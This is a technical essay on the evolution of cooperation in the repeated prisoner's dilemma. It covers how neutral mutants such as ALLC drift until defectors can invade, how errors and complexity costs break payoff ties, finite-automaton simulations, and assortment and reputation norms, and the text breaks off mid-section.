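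*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes cooperation as unavoidably unstable, however sophisticated the players. Boyd's result seems to contradict this, but it assumes that players make errors, while the theorem that no strategy is RAII assumes they don't. Mutants that are neutral in error-free play need not stay neutral once players make errors. Allowing more complicated strategies does not settle the disagreement, because WSLS needs only one round of memory to resist every alternative in Boyd's setting. The paper's claim is therefore right for error-free play but too strong when players make errors.

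Boyd's kind of stability can still be extremely weak. Graser and van Veelen (2024), in *Repeated prisoner's dilemmas with errors*, point out that selection can easily be spread thinly across the situations that players reach only after errors. There are very many such situations, and most rarely occur.

One mutant that illustrates the difficulty plays exactly like WSLS unless its partner defects in each of the first three rounds, in which case it cooperates forever. A WSLS partner needs only two errors to do this, one in the first round and one in the third, because both players defect in the second round anyway. The probability of this is about ε², and at δ = 0.75 with a 1% error rate, the mutant's average loss is about 0.0001. ALLD meets the condition every time and earns 2.44 from the mutant, more than the roughly 2 that the cooperators earn from one another.

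In an infinite population, selection removes this mutant. In a population of a thousand, a disadvantage of 0.0001 will usually matter less than chance, so the mutant can drift almost as freely as ALLC does among TFT players when there are no errors. If the mutant becomes common, ALLD can invade, so a WSLS population can end up defecting even though WSLS is an ESS.

As errors become rarer, even the simple mutants approach neutrality. At δ = 0.75, WSLS's advantage over a rare ALLC player is about 15ε, or 0.00015 if players err once in 100,000 moves. For a fixed population size, the dynamics should therefore approach those of the error-free game, including its indirect invasions. For a fixed error rate, a large enough population restores the advantage of WSLS over ALLC. In an endless game, WSLS keeps its lead of 1.5 over ALLC however rare errors are, because each match still contains many of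 them.

It is harder to say how often almost neutral mutants upset a strategy like WSLS in practice. Kristian Lindgren's simulations, which *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites, produced cycles of cooperation and defection even with occasional mistakes. This suggests errors alone don't reliably stop the cycling, though the result doesn't show which mutants caused it.

The same example is a problem for André, who counts a mutant as able to invade only if it earns strictly more against the resident than the resident earns against itself. Drift requires only that the difference be small for the size of the population, so it can happen without exact ties, which André may well be right to say don't exist in nature. André allows an exception for extremely small populations with strong chance effects, but when the difference is 0.0001, even a thousand players count as a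 small population.

André's rule also prevents reciprocal cooperation from ever starting among defectors in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because the first reciprocator gains nothing from them. André accepts this and argues that the game is a poor model of how reciprocity began. That is reasonable as biology, but it justifies studying a different game rather than ignoring drift in this one.

### Charging for complexity

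A strategy that keeps track of more possibilities may need a larger brain or a longer program. Van Veelen and Garcia represent strategies as finite automata that make no errors, and subtract a cost k for each state. ALLC and ALLD have one state each, while TFT, STFT and WSLS have two. Their prisoner's dilemma pays b for mutual cooperation, c for mutual defection, b + c for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. Subtracting c from all four payoffs gives the donation game with the same b and c, which the numbers below use.

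The cost rules out TFT as an equilibrium. When two TFT players meet, neither uses the defecting state, so a player who switches to ALLC makes the same moves and saves k. The same argument rules out WSLS and any other strategy with a state it never uses against a copy of itself.

A cooperative strategy must therefore use its punishment in ordinary play, and van Veelen and Garcia prove that it must do so at the start. If the strategy reached the state with the worst prospects for its partner only after a round of cooperation, the partner would do better by defecting in that round, since this would save c and couldn't lead to a worse state. So the worst state must be the opening one, and the strategy must defect in it.

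The smallest example has two states. It defects in the first round and then cooperates, but returns to its first state if the partner defects while it is cooperating. At b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, two players using this strategy each earn 0 in the first round and 2 in every later round, for a discounted average of 1.5. Against this strategy, ALLD alternates between earning 0 and 3, for an average of 1.29. The strategy is an equilibrium as long as k is below 0.21.

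The resident strategy still fails the test for indirect invasions. Complexity costs break many ties, but a mutant that defects once and then cooperates unconditionally has two states, just like the resident, so the two tie exactly at any complexity cost k. ALLD earns 2.25 against this mutant and can enter once the mutant's share exceeds about 22%. Without complexity costs, ALLD could enter a TFT population only once ALLC's share reached 56%. The same construction works for every cooperative equilibrium because it never adds a state.

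Complexity costs help ALLD. STFT, its neutral mutant in the error-free game, now loses k for having a second state and gains nothing from it. For any positive k, the one-state version of ALLD is the only ESS. It also has what van Veelen and Garcia call a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share that any mutant must exceed before it can earn more than ALLD. The barrier is always larger than the share TFT needs against ALLD when k = 0, which is 1/6 at δ = 0.75.

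### Almost neutral mutants

In a finite population, a complexity cost of one millionth doesn't lead to defection nearly all the time, although these results suggest that even a tiny cost would. The probability that one strategy replaces another changes continuously with the cost k, so the long-run behaviour at a tiny cost should be close to that at k = 0, where ALLD is no more secure than many cooperative strategies.

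Stability concepts don't capture this because they depend only on whether a mutant does better or worse. As k falls, so does STFT's disadvantage among ALLD players, and STFT becomes what van Veelen and Garcia call "almost neutral". It can then spread by chance and let in a strategy that starts by cooperating, even though the barrier around ALLD stays above 1/6. That barrier protects ALLD against a single mutant strategy, but not against a second one that profits from the first.

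The complexity cost has the opposite effect on TFT. ALLC's advantage over TFT is exactly k, so TFT is not an equilibrium at any positive k. But when k is tiny, ALLC takes over only slightly faster than it would by drift, and TFT lasts about as long as it does with no complexity cost.

Van Veelen and Garcia's simulations fit this account. They used payoffs equivalent to b = 3 and c = 1, with complexity costs of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and zero. Average cooperation rose toward its zero-cost level as the cost fell. At a fixed cost of 0.01 and δ = 0.85, larger populations cooperated less. Small payoff differences affect the outcome more in a larger population, and here they work against cooperation because paths into it typically need extra states and paths out of it don't. In the version published in 2019, van Veelen and Garcia write that average cooperation can be anywhere between zero and its zero-cost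 level, depending on the cost and the population size.

In an endless game without errors, a rare TFT player earns the same as the defectors around it, so the prediction depends on what breaks the tie. TFT wins if the tie-breaker is what each strategy earns against a TFT partner, and ALLD wins if it is which strategy has fewer states. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson used the first tie-breaker in 1992 and found that only strategies that end up cooperating fully can be stable. Oscar Volij used the second in 2002 and found that only ALLD is stable.

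Van Veelen and Garcia associate the cooperative prediction with low complexity costs and small populations, and Volij's prediction with high costs and large populations. In their simulations of the endless game, cooperation was close to zero at a complexity cost of k = 0.1, but it did not approach 100% as k fell. Lower costs also help strategies that cooperate only part of the time and permanently punish any partner who deviates.

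### When errors and costs pull in opposite directions

The payoff advantage of a rare mutant shows how each change breaks the ties from the error-free game at δ = 0.75:

| Rare mutant and resident | Neither | 1% errors | Cost k per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLC among TFT** | 0 | +0.033 | +k |
| **ALLC among WSLS** | 0 | −0.127 | +k |
| **STFT among ALLD** | 0 | −0.007 | −k |

Errors and complexity costs both favour ALLC over TFT, and both protect ALLD from STFT. Complexity costs count against WSLS because its defecting state is useless without errors, but errors favour WSLS because that state then restores cooperation among WSLS players and lets them exploit ALLC.

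The effects of errors and complexity costs add up when both are present. At a 1% error rate, WSLS resists ALLC as long as each state costs less than 0.127. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000 moves, that limit drops to about 0.0015, so a modest cost is enough for ALLC to invade.

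## Measuring indirect invasions in finite populations

Selection doesn't change the proportions in a mixture of TFT and ALLC, so the share of ALLC can rise only by chance. The speed of this drift determines how often a neutral mutant becomes common enough for another strategy to invade.

### The odds of drifting far enough

Suppose one TFT player in a population of 512 mutates into ALLC. ALLC earns the same as TFT, so the expected number of ALLC players stays at one in every later generation. Let p be the probability that ALLC reaches k players before dying out. The expected number of ALLC players when either happens is pk, which must still equal one, so p = 1/k.

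With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, defectors can enter once ALLC exceeds 5/9 of the population and take over once it exceeds 5/6. The odds of getting there from a single copy are:

| Population | ALLC share | Copies needed | Chance | Average time if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5/9 | 285 | 1 in 285 | 360 generations |
| 512 | 5/6 | 427 | 1 in 427 | 660 generations |
| 1,024 | 5/9 | 569 | 1 in 569 | 720 generations |
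| 1,024 | 5/6 | 854 | 1 in 854 | 1,310 generations |

The times assume that each member of a new generation copies a parent drawn at random from the old one. A share p then changes with a variance of p(1 − p)/N per generation, the formula in Physics Today's *Population genetics and range expansions*. A successful mutant takes on average 2N[1 + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)/q] generations to reach share q. Because the whole generation is replaced at once, ALLC can jump past k, which makes the true odds 1 or 2% lower than those in the table.

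Most attempts end almost at once. About 37% of single mutants leave no offspring in the first generation. The route out of defection is shorter, because STFT has to reach only 26% of an ALLD population before TFT or CTFT can invade. In a population of 512, that is 133 copies, and one in 133 STFT mutants reaches that number.

*Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) says that WSLS resists drift by cooperators, but when players make no mistakes, ALLC drifts into a WSLS population with the same odds as in the table.

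### Population size and mutation rate

In a larger population, each ALLC mutant is less likely to spread, but more mutants appear. If each birth produces an ALLC mutant with probability m, Nm mutants appear per generation, and each reaches a share q with probability 1/(qN). The population size cancels, so mutants reach this share at a rate of m/q per generation. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) give the same argument for complete takeover, where q = 1 and the rate equals the mutation rate.

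If every mutation produced ALLC and the mutation rate were 0.0001, ALLC would drift past 5/9 about once in 5,600 generations and past 5/6 about once in 8,300. This calculation leaves out defectors that arrive while ALLC is between 5/9 and 5/6 and send the population back towards TFT.

The crossing takes longer in a larger population, which also produces more mutants per generation. In a population of 512, a successful ALLC lineage takes about 300 generations to get from 5/9 to 5/6, and about 15 new mutants of all kinds appear in that time. In a population of 1,024, the crossing takes nearly 600 generations and about 61 mutants appear. Doubling the population quadruples the number of mutants that could interrupt the crossing. Lowering the mutation rate makes both the attempts and the interruptions rarer.

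Repeated mutation also limits drift directly. Suppose that TFT mutates into ALLC with probability 0.0001 per birth, ALLC mutates back equally often, and no other strategy appears. *Stationary frequencies and mixing times for neutral drift processes with spatial structure* (2018) proves that population size has no effect on the average shares of neutral types, which here are 50% each. But it has a large effect on how far the mixture strays from that average. Physics Today's formula for the long-run distribution gives these figures:

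| Population | Time that ALLC spends above 5/6 |
|---|---|
| 512 | 43% |
| 5,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 0.04% |

The population of 512 usually consists almost entirely of one strategy, while the population of 50,000 stays fairly close to an even mixture of TFT and ALLC. The larger size protects TFT only because the two strategies mutate into each other at equal rates. If TFT turned into ALLC ten times as often as the reverse, ALLC's average share would be 91%, and a large population would stay near that level, where ALLD can take over.

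### A cycle of three strategies

When mutations are extremely rare, each mutant either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that the population then spends almost all its time in states where everyone plays the same strategy. The long-run share of time spent at each strategy depends only on the relative rates of the different mutations and on how likely each mutant is to take over.

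*Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) studies TFT, ALLC and ALLD in finite populations with mutation. The population cycles from ALLD to TFT, then to ALLC and back to ALLD. ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium of the three, yet the time average can be concentrated entirely on TFT.

A small example makes this less surprising. Take 100 players and replace one at a time, choosing parents with probability proportional to payoff (this is called the Moran process). Use payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 0 for being exploited, 4 for exploiting and 1 for mutual defection. The chances that a single mutant takes over are:

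| Resident | Mutant | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | ALLC | 1% | 1% |
| **ALLC** | TFT | 1% | 1% |
| **ALLC** | ALLD | 26% | 26% |
| **ALLD** | TFT | 0.4% | 4.5% |

The two remaining replacements, of TFT by ALLD and of ALLD by ALLC, practically never happen. If all mutants are equally common and very rare, the population spends its time as follows:

| | TFT | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
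| **δ = 0.75** | 29% | 1% | 70% |
| **δ = 0.9** | 80% | 3% | 17% |

It takes an average of 100 ALLC mutants before one drifts to 100% of a TFT population, and ALLD usually takes over soon afterwards. Replacing ALLD with TFT takes about 250 TFT mutants at δ = 0.75 but only 22 at δ = 0.9. TFT is therefore more common than ALLD if a TFT mutant is more likely than a neutral mutant to take over an ALLD population.

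In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, with occasional errors and 100 players, a single TFT mutant takes over a population of ALLD with probability 0.013, slightly above the neutral threshold of 0.01. ALLC then easily invades TFT, and defectors invade ALLC.

Without errors, only the route from TFT to ALLD is an indirect invasion. On the way back, TFT has to spread against selection until, by chance, it passes the threshold in its pairwise contest with ALLD. With 500 players instead of 100, the chance of success at δ = 0.75 falls to roughly one in 3.5 million, and the population is all ALLD more than 99.9% of the time. A large population with only these three strategies would hardly ever leave defection. If STFT is also available, the population can leave by drift, and the rate at which STFT drifts past its threshold doesn't fall as the population grows.

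### Letting every finite automaton compete

To find out whether populations take such routes when nobody has chosen the strategies in advance, García and van Veelen simulate finite automata with no limit on the number of states. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the method. The first generation consists entirely of one-state ALLD players. Each later generation goes through these steps:

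1. All players pair up at random and play one repeated game, whose length is also random.
2. Each member of the next generation copies a parent, drawn with probability proportional to payoff.
3. Each new player mutates with a small probability. The mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes the move in one state or redirects one transition.

A sequence of such mutations connects any two automata, but some sequences are much shorter than others. A single mutation can turn TFT into ALLC, and one also turns the one-state version of ALLC into ALLD.

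The paper illustrates the method with populations of 512 and 1,024, a continuation probability of 0.75 and a mutation rate of 0.0001. The payoffs are again 3, 0, 4 and 1. Adding 1 to each of the donation game's payoffs has no effect under the replicator equation but weakens selection here, because reproduction depends on the ratio of payoffs. A lone ALLD player in a TFT population earns 1.75 while the others earn 3, so it leaves 0.58 offspring on average.

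In these runs, a new mutant can appear before an earlier one has taken over or died out. With 512 players, a new mutant arrives about every 20 generations, while a neutral mutant that takes over needs about 1,000 generations on average. The simulations therefore include mixtures of several strategies and interrupted invasions, which Fudenberg and Imhof's limit excludes.

### Checking for a Nash equilibrium

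Comparing a resident with every possible rival would never end, because there are infinitely many automata. García and van Veelen calculate the highest payoff that any partner could obtain from the resident instead. Let V(i) be the best average payoff a partner can expect when the resident is in state i. Then

V(i) = the larger, over the partner's two possible moves, of (1 − δ) × (payoff now) + δ × V(next state)

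The program starts with low values of V and applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge, as they always do when δ is below 1. The resident is a Nash equilibrium if its payoff against a copy of itself equals V at its opening state.

For TFT, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75 in the donation game, V is 2 in the cooperating state and 1.25 in the defecting state. A partner who cooperates in the first round gets 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 2. A partner who defects gets at most 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1.25 ≈ 1.69. TFT also earns 2 against itself, so it passes the test.

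A mutant is neutral only if its payoff exactly ties the resident's, so a small rounding error could change the result. The program therefore finds a best reply to the resident and compares its payoff against the resident with the resident's payoff against itself, calculating both in the same way. It also reduces each automaton to its smallest equivalent form, since two automata with different states can represent the same strategy.

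In large populations the dominant strategies were almost always Nash equilibria. The check covers only pure strategies, so the measured time at equilibrium is a lower bound.

### Counting the ways out

Constant mutation keeps a simulated population changing. To avoid recording every stray mutant as a change, García and van Veelen rank the strategies by share and keep the smallest number that together make up at least 90% of the population. A population with 92% TFT counts as TFT, and one with 60% TFT, 35% ALLC and 5% of something else counts as a mixture of TFT and ALLC. If the top three strategies make up less than 90%, the population goes into a residual class, which is rare in these runs.

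The count begins when the population reaches an equilibrium by some means other than a neutral mutant. From there, the program follows any sequence of neutral mutants until a strategy with an advantage or a disadvantage enters:

- If the sequence contains at least one neutral mutant and ends with an advantageous one, it counts as one indirect invasion.
- If it ends with a disadvantageous mutant, it counts as another kind of exit, whether or not neutral mutants came first.

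A long run of neutral replacements followed by one advantageous mutant therefore counts as one indirect invasion. Counting one from each equilibrium along the way would inflate the total.

By these rules, García and van Veelen found that indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

Some of that increase occurs because selection is more reliable in a larger population. A mutant counts as having entered once it passes 10%, even if it later dies out. A mutant that earns 1% less than the resident passes 10% about 57% as often as a neutral mutant in a population of 512, and about 30% as often in a population of 1,024. No pure mutant has an advantage over a neutrally stable resident, so once selection reliably removes inferior mutants, nearly every exit has to begin with a neutral one. The share should therefore be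 close to 100% even if exits are very rare. The stronger evidence is that populations kept leaving their equilibria during runs of manageable length.

The rules can also count an invasion that fails. For example, defectors who enter a population of 30% TFT and 70% ALLC die out after reaching about a fifth of it. At that peak, ALLC and TFT together make up less than 90% of the population, so it counts as a mixture of all three strategies. If the population began at TFT, the sequence counts as an indirect invasion, even though the defectors have restored TFT's majority. It is unclear how many of the recorded invasions ended this way.

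Mixed populations could bias the result in the same direction. García and van Veelen note that mixtures of two strategies usually end when one of them takes over by chance, against selection. The Nash check can't verify these mixtures, so a count of only verified equilibria would leave out exits that are mostly not indirect. The 90% threshold also counts a mixture as pure when one strategy has less than a tenth of the population.

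None of these problems makes it likely that indirect invasions are unimportant in large populations, but readers shouldn't take the difference between 80% and 100% too literally. It would help to repeat the count with thresholds of 80% and 95%, and with a requirement that the old resident disappear.

### How much cooperation results

The transition counts don't show how long the population stays cooperative between invasions. In 2010, van Veelen and García expected that indirect invasions would leave it "reasonably" cooperative on average. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García, Rand and colleagues reported that defection was substantially more frequent than cooperation when players met at random. Their simulations also allowed any finite automaton as a mutant, and the population kept moving back and forth between cooperation and defection.

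The balance depends partly on which mutants are likely to arise. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) revisited the case of TFT, ALLC and ALLD without assuming that every strategy mutates equally often into every other. They found less cooperation under plausible alternatives. However, *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that more mutation can raise cooperation, and attributes this to the diversity that mutation maintains.

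Van Veelen and colleagues found a much larger effect from assortment, where players meet others with their own strategy more often than they would by chance. Even a little assortment, combined with repetition, led to high levels of cooperation through conditional strategies.

The thresholds on the two routes suggest why. Let a fraction r of each player's encounters be with its own strategy and the rest with partners drawn at random. A few ALLD players can then enter a mixture of TFT and ALLC once the share of ALLC exceeds

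((b − c)/(1 − r) − (1 − δ)b) / (δb)

In the opposite direction, a few TFT players benefit from meeting each other, so they need less help from STFT to enter a population of defectors. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75:

| Assortment r | ALLC needed for ALLD to enter | STFT needed for TFT to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 26% |
| 5% | 60% | 15% |
| 10% | 65% | 3% |
| 20% | 78% | none |

Five per cent of assortment barely protects TFT from ALLD, but it nearly halves the share of STFT needed to escape defection. TFT can invade ALLD without any STFT once r exceeds

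(1 − δ)c / (b − δc)

The threshold for r here is 1/9. In a single round, ALLC needs r above c/b, or 1/3, to invade ALLD. Repetition therefore cuts the assortment needed to start cooperation to a third of its single-round value.

These thresholds cover only two of the many routes in the automata simulations and do not predict the average level of cooperation. They show how a small amount of assortment can favor cooperation without ending indirect invasions. At r = 10%, ALLC can still drift past 65% and allow defectors to invade, but the population needs very little drift to recover.

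When assortment is high, more repetition does not always help cooperation because, as the Max Planck Society explains in *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), reciprocity can also protect less cooperative residents. At r = 40%, ALLC can invade ALLD in a single-round game. In a very long game, however, residents might cooperate with each other only every second round and permanently punish any departure from this pattern. They average about 1 per round. A mutant that tries to cooperate every round earns 2 per round from its own kind but, once punishment begins, at most 0 from residents. Its average is at most about 0.8, which is less than the residents earn, so it cannot invade.

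Players can also create assortment by choosing whom to stay with. In Graser and colleagues' game with partner choice, a cooperative resident can leave defectors and stay with its own kind. Defectors looking for a new partner then mostly find one another. At b = 3 and δ = 0.8, ALLD has a smaller basin against this resident and its neutral mutant than in the corresponding contest with a resident that creates no assortment. Failed invasions also remove more of the neutral mutant. While ALLD is rare, however, the resident that creates no assortment keeps ALLD's payoff lower.

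## Choosing which third strategies to test against a reciprocal one

García and van Veelen's simulations can produce any finite automaton, but someone testing one resident usually starts with a few rivals. One rival must be able to enter the resident's population unopposed, and another must earn more against that first mutant than against the resident. When the resident is TFT, ALLC fills the first role and ALLD the second. Other reciprocators have different weaknesses, and some third strategies harm the resident without profiting themselves.

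### Strategies that enter unopposed

Without mistakes, strategies that never defect first all tie with one another, so ALLC, TF2T and forgiving versions of TFT can drift into a population of TFT, WSLS or grim trigger.

Bendor and Swistak give two reasons to expect such mutants. First, nobody retaliates where everyone cooperates, so the capacity to retaliate may decay, making players more forgiving. Second, players who learn by imitation see only cooperation, so they can't tell how the players they copy would respond to a defection and may become more or less forgiving than those players.

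A reciprocal strategy can forgive some defections without letting ALLD invade. Generous tit for tat (GTFT) always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. At b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75, ALLD earns 0.75 + 2.25q from GTFT, so it can invade a pure GTFT population only if q exceeds 5/9. This matches the earlier threshold for the share of ALLC that lets ALLD invade a TFT population, because ALLD's average payoff depends only on the overall fraction of defections that its partners forgive.

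In an endless game, the limit on q is 1 − c/b, or 2/3. The simulated populations in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) cluster around ALLD and GTFT, with q mostly below this limit when players remember all their payoffs. Keeping q below the limit protects GTFT from ALLD but not from ALLC, which ties with it.

Errors break these ties in a direction that depends on the resident strategy. ALLC gains on TFT, as shown earlier, but loses to WSLS. ALLC also does better than GTFT whenever q is below 5/9, because retaliating raises a GTFT player's payoff by 1 but lowers it by 2.25(1 − q) on average in the next round.

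A resident can keep ALLC out by opening with a handshake, a fixed sequence of moves that lets it recognise its own kind. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) estimated takeover chances for all pairs of 164 strategies in populations of 2 to 14, and found that the strategies that best resisted invasion had handshakes. One of them, Collective Strategy, cooperates, then defects, and afterwards cooperates only with partners who made the same two moves and have not defected since. At δ = 0.75, it earns 1.625 against itself, and ALLC earns −0.25 against it.

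The handshake does not remove the problem. A mutant that cooperates, defects and then cooperates forever also earns 1.625, and it never punishes. ALLD earns 2.44 from this mutant and can enter once the mutant's share passes 52%. So for a resident with a handshake, the neutral mutant to test is a copy of the resident that never punishes, rather than ALLC. The proof that no strategy is RAII uses the same kind of mutant.

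### Strategies that profit from forgiveness

ALLD isn't always the best exploiter, though it is the obvious strategy to try next. STFT defects only once against a forgiving partner. An alternator defects in the first round and every second round after that, whatever its partner does. The table gives the share of ALLC that each needs before it can enter, at b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.75. The GTFT in the table forgives one defection in three, the rate that *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) gives for the payoffs of Axelrod's tournaments.

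| Resident | ALLD enters above | STFT enters above | Alternator enters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 56% | 74% | 56% |
| **Grim trigger** | 56% | 85% | 75% |
| **GTFT, q = 1/3** | 33% | 44% | 33% |
| **WSLS** | 22% | 80% | 60% |
| **TF2T** | 41% | 0% | 0% |

Of these residents, WSLS is the most vulnerable to ALLD, because ALLD already earns 1.71 against it and needs relatively few ALLC players to earn more than 2. WSLS is one of the safer residents against STFT.

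TF2T has the opposite weakness. It resists ALLD fairly well, but STFT earns 2.25 against it and the alternator earns 2.57, so both can invade it directly. STFT then coexists with TF2T, while the alternator replaces it completely. A test that used only ALLD as the exploiter would miss both invasions.

Grim trigger is at least as hard to enter as the others in every column. This holds only if players make no mistakes.

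If players can leave their partners, another strategy worth testing is the Free Rider of Enquist and Leimar (1993), which Brembs describes as a defector that moves on as soon as its partner stops cooperating. It needs no neutral mutant to invade TFT, because it leaves before TFT can punish it. With b = 3 and c = 1, if finding a new partner takes τ rounds, TFT resists Free Riders only when partnerships last longer than 3τ/(2τ − 1) rounds on average. If the search takes one round, partnerships must last more than three rounds on average. If it takes half a round or less, TFT cannot resist Free Riders however long partnerships last.

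### A third strategy that breaks the tie

A neutral mutant doesn't always have to wait for chance to make it common. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that reciprocal strategies are less secure than Axelrod had concluded. Brembs sets out their argument with TFT as the resident, TF2T as the neutral mutant, and recurrent mutation that keeps a few STFT players in the population:

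| Payoff to row | against TFT | against TF2T | against STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 2 | 2 | 0.71 |
| **TF2T** | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| **STFT** | 1.29 | 2.25 | 0 |

TFT and STFT take turns defecting throughout the match, while TF2T and STFT both cooperate from the second round on. TF2T earns δb − c from STFT, and TFT earns that amount divided by 1 + δ. TF2T therefore earns more than TFT whenever δ exceeds c/b, which is also the condition for TFT to resist ALLD. Brembs gives an equivalent threshold for Boyd and Lorberbaum's proof, which covers every pure strategy.

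At this stage, STFT earns 1.29 from TFT while the residents earn 2, so it would disappear if mutation did not replace it. Introducing STFT once at 1% raises the ratio of TF2T to TFT by less than 1% before STFT dies out. If mutation keeps STFT at 1%, TF2T grows from 1% to 74% in about 1,050 time units.

From there STFT can spread without further mutation. TFT disappears, and the population settles at 5/6 TF2T and 1/6 STFT, the same proportions that CTFT reached with STFT. Cooperation continues without TFT, but ALLC earns exactly as much as TF2T in this mix, because STFT defects once against either and then cooperates. ALLC can therefore replace TF2T by drift, and ALLD can enter once ALLC makes up more than 46% of the population.

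Unlike STFT, ALLD breaks the tie between TFT and TF2T in TFT's favor. TF2T loses c twice to a defector and TFT only once, a difference of 0.19 per encounter at δ = 0.75. If both intruders are rare, TF2T gains on TFT when there are more than 7 STFT players for every 20 ALLD players. ALLC, which never stops cooperating with defectors, needs more than 28 for every 20. Rare defectors restored the TFT population in the earlier three-strategy example, but that result depends on which defectors appear, because a steady supply of a few STFT players gradually reduces TFT's share.

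### Extortionate and generous strategies

Zero-determinant strategies, which Press and Dyson described in 2012, remember one round and can fix a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. An extortioner keeps its payoff at a fixed multiple of its partner's. A generous strategy ensures that it bears the larger part of any shortfall from full cooperation.

With b = 3 and c = 1, both kinds have simple examples in an endless game. An extortioner that cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates, and never after a defection, always earns twice what its partner earns. GTFT with q = 2/7 is the generous counterpart, because it falls short of 2 by twice as much as its partner does. Without errors, the average payoffs are:

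| Payoff to row | against TFT | against GTFT | against ALLC | against extortioner | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **GTFT** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.29 |
| **ALLC** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.14 | −1 |
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 0 | 0 |
| **ALLD** | 0 | 0.86 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner is a weaker exploiter than ALLD. It can enter a mixture of TFT and ALLC only when ALLC exceeds 87.5%, while ALLD can enter above 67%. In a population of ALLC, the extortioner spreads only to 20%, because extortioners earn nothing from each other, whereas ALLD would take over.

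The extortioner may matter more as a tie-breaker. ALLC and GTFT both earn more from it than TFT does, so rare extortioners favour forgiving players, as rare STFT players do. Extortioners also help a population leave defection, because they tie with ALLD in every mixture of the two, and once they exceed 47%, even ALLC can invade. This fits the result of Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), summarised in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that extortioners can catalyse cooperation but are never a stable outcome of evolution.

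Stewart and Plotkin argued in 2013 that generous zero-determinant strategies are robust against invaders. The table shows that a partner earns the full 2 from GTFT only by always cooperating, so a single mutant can at best tie. This robustness does not rule out an indirect invasion. ALLC ties with GTFT, and ALLD can then invade once ALLC exceeds 53% of the population, a lower threshold than for TFT.

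Knight and colleagues found that zero-determinant strategies did not do particularly well in populations of more than two. In populations of two, one extortioner ranked sixteenth, with an average takeover chance of 59%, compared with 65% for ALLD and 50% for a neutral mutant. Knight and colleagues suggest that their results disagree with the theory behind these strategies because their matches had a fixed number of rounds, whereas the theory uses long-run averages. Either way, extortioners are not among the first strategies to try against a reciprocator.

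### The same triangle in reputation games

In indirect reciprocity, players rarely meet the same partner twice, so they rely on reputations. TFT is replaced by discriminators, who help recipients with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study discriminators, ALLC and ALLD under four social norms in *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*. All four norms give a good reputation for helping a good recipient and a bad one for refusing, but they differ in how they judge behaviour towards bad recipients.

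Jiang and colleagues let the payoffs depend on the state of the environment, and one fixed state gives the ordinary donation game. With b = 3, c = 1 and their error rate of 2% for both actions and judgements, their formulas give a rare ALLC player the following advantage over discriminators:

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | ALLC's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scoring** | good | bad | +1.18 |
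| **Stern Judging** | bad | good | −0.14 |
| **Simple Standing** | good | good | −0.04 |
| **Shunning** | bad | bad | −0.65 |

Discriminators beat ALLD from any share above 35% under all four norms, so testing them against ALLD alone would not distinguish the norms. Adding ALLC shows that Scoring differs from the rest, because it punishes discriminators for refusing to help defectors. Under the other three norms, discriminators resist both rivals. Under Shunning, however, only about a third of discriminators have a good reputation at any time, so they mostly refuse to help each other.

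Under Scoring, ALLC spreads by selection until discriminators are down to 35% of the population. The payoff formulas of Jiang and colleagues imply that defectors can drift into this mixture, because at exactly 35% discriminators ALLD earns the same as the other two strategies, whatever the split between ALLC and ALLD. Once defectors exceed about 43% of the population, a small further loss of discriminators lets ALLD take over. Jiang and colleagues call the mixture stable and write that its two strategies jointly resist defectors, which is a stronger claim than their formulas support.

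Under Scoring, ALLD remains a possible end state even when cooperation improves the environment and defection degrades it. With the same feedback under Stern Judging, discriminators take over from every starting mixture in the example with b = 3.

Errors matter here for the same reason as with WSLS. If everyone starts with a good reputation and nobody errs, a population of discriminators and ALLC players contains no bad recipients. The two strategies then behave identically under all four norms, and ALLC is neutral again.

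### A third strategy that protects ALLC

A third strategy can also save a resident that would lose to a single rival. Pal and colleagues start with 100 players who all use ALLC in an endless game with rare errors, then switch one to ALLD. The benefit is 5 and the cost is 1, and players reproduce in proportion to the exponential of their payoff. Without a third strategy, the paper's formula gives ALLD a 65% chance of taking over and ALLC a 35% chance of surviving by luck.

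Pal and colleagues then added a danger signal. As long as any ALLD player is present, each offspring of an ALLC player becomes a rescuer with probability μ. For the rescuer, they tried all 16 deterministic strategies that remember one round, and they counted a run as a success only if ALLC regained the whole population.

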